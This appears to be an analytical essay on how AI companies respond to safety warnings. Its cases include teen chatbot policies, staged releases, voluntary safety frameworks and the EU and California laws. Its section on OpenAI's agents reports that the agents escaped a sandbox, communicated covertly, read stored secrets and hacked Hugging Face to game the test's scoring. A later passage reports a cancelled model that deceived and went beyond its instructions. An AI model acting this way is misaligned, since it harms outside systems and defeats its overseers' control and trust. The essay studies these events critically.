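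In August, after Reuters asked about the rules, Meta deleted the passages and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Two weeks after the article appeared, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. Meta's staff had objected in early 2024, about a year and a half before the company changed the rules and about two years before it suspended access.

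Meta changed the rules within days of a Reuters reporter obtaining the document. It had written and approved the rules itself, so it almost certainly knew what they said before Reuters made them public. Incentives therefore explain this case unusually well, much as they explain why Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police.

Ignorance could still explain some of the delay. A senior lawyer can approve a page in a document that long without reading it carefully, and the messages from 2024 don't show that the people who objected to the companions had seen the passage about children. But ignorance can't explain why Meta refused to give parents an off switch, since staff had asked for one directly. Meta most likely refused because it wanted young users and was afraid that rivals would get them first.

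### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI let people talk for hours with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Two Texas families filed another suit that December. The lawsuits gave the company's executives clear notice of the danger, but Character.AI seems to have had some concerns already, since it had raised the app's age rating to 17 a few months before the first suit.

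Character.AI had more to lose from excluding minors than Meta, which has many other products. The company said that less than 10% of its users were under 18, but it relied largely on people to give their real age, so the true share could have been higher. Conversation was also its whole product, so a teenager who could no longer chat with the characters had little reason to open the app.

The company did not close open-ended chat to under-18s until November 25, 2025, 13 months after the first lawsuit, but it made smaller changes sooner. On the day Garcia sued, it announced notices about time spent on the app, a link to a suicide prevention line, and changes to the model for minors. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and later began sending parents weekly summaries of their children's activity.

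The delay is partly reasonable if executives believed that better filters would make the conversations safe. They needed time to find out, and reliably checking the ages of millions of people is difficult. Researchers also disagree about how often a chatbot worsens a vulnerable teenager's distress, because many people who turn to chatbots are already unhappy. A company could look at the same evidence as Garcia and honestly favour filters over a ban.

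The timing of the ban suggests that outside pressure mattered too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and on October 28 two US senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors. Character.AI announced its ban the next day and cited questions from regulators as one reason.

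Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who founded the company and built the service, were less exposed to these consequences than the company was. They had returned to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, as part of a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. They had therefore been paid for the product's growth before the company incurred most of the legal costs.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including Garcia. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Anyone with an unpaid claim now has to compete with the company's other creditors, as the victims of any bankrupt developer would.

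### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

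When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security investigation, repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. The warning from May had not reached the leaders responsible for that response, and they did not know that the agents had been communicating or how much it mattered. The main attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

Stopping the test on June 27 would probably have delayed OpenAI by a few days, while closely monitoring all such tests would have been much more expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous, such as its largest training runs, but left out some tests in which models could use tools.

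Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, and on July 20 it discovered that its own agents were responsible. The delay was about eight weeks from the first observation in May and 22 days from the alert in June.

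#### An outside investigation with limits

OpenAI invited METR to investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get a passing score anyway.

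Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

The investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so nearly all the public evidence on that question comes from the company. METR also worried that an unwelcome report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked on its side of the investigation. They dispute the company's reasons, and the dismissals are unlikely to have made cooperation between developers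 and investigators easier.

#### Ignorance and haste

Ignorance explains the missed warnings in May and June better than greed does. OpenAI had little to gain by letting the agents continue, and they did it serious harm. Axios reports that the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including login details for the security tool that had raised the alert. If OpenAI's leaders had understood what was happening, they would surely have stopped the test out of self-interest alone. But the group that knew about the agents' behaviour was different from the group that had to decide what to do about it.

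Incentives better explain why OpenAI knew so little. Executives had already put speed first when two employees complained about poor monitoring. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Better monitoring could have caught this trend before the tests began. Faster tests and less monitoring saved money and time in the short run, and nobody working to the release schedule bore the consequences of what OpenAI missed.

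#### Two pauses

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run further. It announced the pause on August 18, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates it to late July. The company wrote that the extra security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Besides the attack, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

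OpenAI's first repairs weren't enough. On September 20, an agent again reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until October 1. Kahn points out that this was the first such incident the company had reported since its August improvements. OpenAI put impressive effort into responding to the July attack, but it needed at least two attempts to make a change that worked.

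In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a broader set of rules covering research, use inside the company and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

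That figure doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem. Under the August rules, the monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. The old failure took weeks because people who saw the signs didn't recognise or report the danger. A faster switch helps only if a person or an automatic system triggers it.

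#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He describes the hack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and counts it among "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

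OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

This is relevant to blame but doesn't establish the cause. Several companies would make the same mistake if the whole industry misunderstood its models, but also if they were all under the same pressure to test quickly. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack, although they were surely harder to recognise at the time than they seem now. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

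### Models that companies held back

Developers have also acted on warnings before any serious harm occurred. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

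OpenAI could wait nine months because it had no product based on GPT-2. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and the announcement was good publicity. Two graduate students built and published a similar model that August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so OpenAI could not have kept the technology to itself much longer. The staged release did give other researchers time to study smaller versions first, which was useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous.

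Google held back its chatbots for longer, and with more at stake. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but gave the public no general access to either. Shazeer and De Freitas, who had worked on them, wanted a release and left to found Character.AI, so Google's caution helped create a less cautious competitor. Shazeer later complained that large companies saw too much brand risk in launching anything fun.

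Google had business reasons to delay releasing a chatbot. One that invented facts could damage trust in its search engine, and one that answered questions directly could reduce clicks on search ads. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. It opened Bard to the public in March as an experiment, with access limited at first. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI review team overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. The team's head replied that she had passed on the reviewers' concerns and that senior leaders had made the decision.

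This is some of the strongest evidence that competition can end a company's restraint. Google had known for years that chatbots invented facts, and they still did, but waiting now risked letting a rival take over how people search for information. Google had also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. That may have reassured executives about Google's reputation, but they could infer very little from it about whether Bard was safe.

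Two developers held back or limited models in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The restriction suited both safety and business fairly well, because although Anthropic lost some sales, the partners included valuable customers and the announcement advertised the model's capabilities.

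OpenAI made a more expensive decision on September 28, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had already delayed the previous version, Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level that requires its strongest safeguards. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception in GPT-6.1 Astra and that the model did more than it had been asked without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a product.

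The cancellation counts against the idea that a company under financial and competitive pressure will always release what it has. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states had told it to preserve documents. If OpenAI had released a model it knew to be deceptive and the model had caused harm, the company would have been in serious trouble. Its staff had also just learned how badly a test could go wrong, so its knowledge and incentives had both changed since the spring.

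OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost a launch and perhaps several weeks of sales by cancelling the earlier model. That is still far more than it lost by staging GPT-2's release, and the cancelled model was nearly ready.

The table compares the cases. For models that a company held back, the time shown is how long the restriction lasted, where known.

| Case | Main cost of acting | What the company did | Time | Likeliest explanation |
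|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the language-model paper, 2020 | Slower work on an important technology | Told its authors to withdraw it or remove their names | No clear end date | Commercial interest, with some honest disagreement |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Fewer returning users | Withdrew it and promised tests for sycophancy | 3 days after the rollout, 18 months after public research | Growth, with some misjudgement at launch |
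| Meta's chatbot rules, 2024 to 2026 | Less use by teenagers | Deleted the passages, then suspended teenagers' access | About 18 months, then 2 years | Growth and fear of losing young users to rivals |
| Character.AI and minors, 2024 to 2025 | Losing its teenage users | Added filters, then closed open-ended chat to minors | 13 months after the first lawsuit | Dependence on engagement, with real doubt about which fix would work |
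| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | A stopped test, or about 20% more computing for monitoring | Stopped the tests, paused training and rebuilt its safeguards | About 8 weeks to stop the tests | Ignorance of the danger, made worse by pressure to test quickly |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Very little | Released it in stages | Held back 9 months | Caution was cheap |
| Google's early chatbots, 2020 to 2023 | Little until ChatGPT appeared | Withheld them, then launched Bard | Held back about 3 years | Reputation and search revenue favoured waiting until a rival appeared |
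| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Some sales | Limited it to selected organisations | Limited from its announcement | Safety and business interests mostly agreed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A planned launch | Cancelled it | Never released | New knowledge and heavy outside scrutiny |

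## Voluntary commitments and binding rules

OpenAI slowed its training in the summer of 2026 partly because its next model, Astra, might have reached a danger level defined in advance in the company's safety framework. This published policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework should shorten delays in responding to a danger, because executives decide how to respond before they have a launch date to meet. But the company can rewrite its own policy, so the framework helps only if the company follows it even when that becomes expensive.

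### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Most set a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters for dangerous questions and better protection against model theft. If the safeguards aren't ready, the stricter frameworks require the company to stop.

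METR proposed safety policies for AI companies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. Nine of the 12 set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, while all 12 included a procedure for changing the policy.

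Companies have several possible reasons to publish a framework when no law requires it. Anthropic (2026) writes that it wanted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for a launch. It also hoped competitors would copy the policy and governments would draw on it for laws. A framework can also impress customers, attract safety-minded job candidates, or help a company argue that no law is necessary.

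A company that mainly wants to look responsible is likely to put its effort into reports and announcements, while one that believes in its framework is likely to also do safety work that nobody outside will notice.

### Scores for promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against eight commitments they had made in 2023 or 2024, including outside testing, protecting models from theft, and research on risks to society. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered each question separately, and the whole team discussed the quarter of the answers on which the two differed.

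The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect employees who might steal or sabotage a model. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper elsewhere gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

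Companies seem to have kept the promises that outsiders can see them keep and neglected the others, but the scoring method would produce this pattern even if they had neglected none. The companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, yet one that guarded its models well without describing how would have scored zero. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models of that kind. A good score also doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did, since the company might have done the same work without it.

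The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, asks whether companies do enough, not just whether they do what they promised. Its grades are much harsher:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
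| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" is about preparing for AI that could escape human control. The three leading companies did worst on this and best on sharing information.

Seven outside reviewers gave the grades using 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. They may well be right about the danger, but a panel of sceptics would probably have given higher grades for existential safety.

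The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey also got the four lowest overall scores, so some of their bad grades may reflect missing answers more than carelessness. Mistral, one of the four, objects that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safeguards.

Many large companies that use AI don't mention its risks at all. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 public documents for 24 kinds of AI risk, using a language model to classify passages and people to check the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.

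Of the companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Hardly any company in the study mentioned the danger of racing to release AI at the expense of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither had publicly traded shares when the researchers drew it in December 2025. Acknowledging a risk is much easier than acting on it, although a company can manage a risk without writing about it.

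### What four developers changed

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this requirement when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to do the latter alone.

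Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists three situations in which competitors affect what the company must do:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
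- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two are conditional commitments, which lapse or weaken if circumstances among rivals change. None of the three covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but doesn't promise one.

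A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition requires overall progress to speed up, so it would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down by as much.

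Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it decided that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it.

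Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and since April the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of any report. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing risks that other developers already create, both the board and the trust have to approve the report. This gives the trustees more influence over a dangerous model than their power to appoint directors does, but the board only has to consult them before changing the policy.

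Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

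These conditions are fairly strict for one company, but the clause could do more damage if every company had one. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. Each of the three could lower its safeguards to 4, still have stronger ones than the fourth, and argue that it had added little to the existing danger. They would have to announce the change, so outsiders could at least see this happening.

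*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, calls the new text better organised but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it mostly doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also expected to update the framework again before any model reached the "Critical" level, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026 when it announced that Astra might have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had already paused some training and tightened its security, so it acted before it had updated its written policy.

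Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking extra precautions, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta promised in 2025 to "stop development" of any model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, but its thresholds depend on how far the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta could perhaps argue that its own model had not reached the threshold.

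The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". But seven months earlier, METR had counted all four among the companies with conditions for halting development. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the reviewers may have been describing later changes, or they may consider a promise weaker once it depends on what rivals do.

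### Retreat or correction

Many people see these revisions as a retreat under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

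Anthropic gives a longer explanation, saying it corrected a policy that one company could not make work alone. The policy's thresholds proved ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial didn't settle whether they would help someone make a weapon. Governments also did less than Anthropic had hoped. The strongest level of security, meant to withstand the most capable foreign states, isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

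This argument is convincing about the safeguards but less so about the pause. A company may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service, but it can always stop training, and the original policy required a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's real objection is that if it paused alone, it would lose its place among the leading developers and might not make the world safer. It could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had larger rivals, although governments have since been slower to act than it had hoped.

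In its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if its competitors are equally careful, which suggests that it would have kept its earlier promise under different incentives. Incentives therefore explain at least part of the change, even if the change was sensible. Anthropic could be right that pausing alone would do little good and also be glad to avoid the disadvantages of pausing.

The pattern of changes could help show which motive was stronger. A company correcting a mistake should drop the promises that fail when it acts alone and keep those that don't depend on anyone else. Removing the pause fits this fairly well. The weaker rule on insiders fits less well, because a company doesn't need its rivals' help to guard against its own employees. That change also came in the same month that the safeguards came into use, which looks more like a retreat, though Anthropic's technical reason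 for it may be sound.

The conditional commitments will provide a better test if their conditions are ever met. If Anthropic had a highly capable model and a clear lead, and delayed for months to make the model safe, it would be much easier to believe that the company had only wanted to avoid pausing alone. The critics would look right if it instead redefined the threshold or found a reason to doubt its lead.

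A company that gave up a promise only because its rivals weren't bound by it should support a law that binds everyone. Both companies have asked for common rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together and for governments to change developers' incentives. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed safety checks that developers would have to pass before building more capable models. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass the check. Supporting a bill with a strict limit and a date would be more persuasive.

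The companies' actions later in 2026 suggest that they had not simply given up on caution. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay that its policy did not require. These pauses were short, though, and OpenAI's followed serious failures. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If OpenAI made this a firm rule, it would be stricter than the company's old framework.

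### Rules with penalties

A law can stop a company from abandoning a promise when rivals don't make the same one. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its developer. California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026.

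| | EU AI Act | California's S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter rules for the most powerful models | Mainly frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main safety duty | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough | The Commission, guided by a code of practice | Mostly the company |
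| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For the hypothetical company that would bear a tenth of the harm from its model, a three-week delay costs $50 million more than it saves. Even if the company were certain to pay California's maximum fine for one violation, avoiding that fine would justify only about eight more hours of delay.

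If the company had worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. It would then wait if skipping the fix raised its chance of paying that fine by about 3.3 percentage points. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

Developers of the most powerful models, whether based in Europe or selling there, can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to METR, the code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

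S.B. 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. This should make existing promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gives other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

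Companies can also separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework still includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Companies have good reasons to do this, since each law defines the risks differently, but a regulator may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

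### The example of carbon reporting

Reporting rules can change what companies do even if the rules don't require any improvement. From 2013, the United Kingdom required listed companies to include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues (2021, cited by Saeri and colleagues) found that these companies then cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

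Comparing British companies with other European ones provides better evidence than a fall in emissions alone would, because fuel prices and recessions affected both groups. The British companies may still have differed in other ways, such as being subject to other national climate policies.

AI companies might respond less to compulsory reporting. Investors can compare tonnes of carbon between companies and from year to year, but there is no such unit for the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. A company can also reduce its emissions gradually, and often saves money on energy by doing so, whereas a safeguard may require it to postpone its most valuable product. The 8% is therefore a reason to expect compulsory reporting to have some effect on AI companies, but it is not an estimate of the size of that effect.

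### Objections to binding rules

Compliance takes time and money, and small companies find this hardest, so S.B. 53 applies most of its duties only to large developers. But even a rich company has a limited number of people who can test a frontier model, and paperwork takes time away from that testing. Anthropic found that its own three-month deadline made teams prioritise frequent assessments over more thorough tests and better methods. A deadline set by law could have the same effect, and a company could not change it on its own.

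Vague rules encourage box-ticking. One White House commitment was to protect children, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with child safety organisations even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. A regulator enforcing an equally vague law would struggle to judge compliance any better. Precise rules are easier to check but can become outdated. Anthropic abandoned detailed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid.

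The industry also has a lot of influence over the rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Lawmakers who start from existing practice know that companies can comply. But if the law only requires what the leading developers already do, it will mainly affect companies that had no framework or would otherwise have dropped theirs. Preventing companies from dropping their frameworks is still useful, provided the law also stops them from lowering their standards.

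The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Without such an exemption, a university might need a lawyer to study a dangerous model. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and a company could argue that the exemption covers such work even when it causes damage. Opponents could reply that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage their risks throughout development.

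S.B. 53 covers some risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. However, the Hugging Face attack probably fell well short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, so California's attorney general had to rely on other laws when he sued OpenAI.
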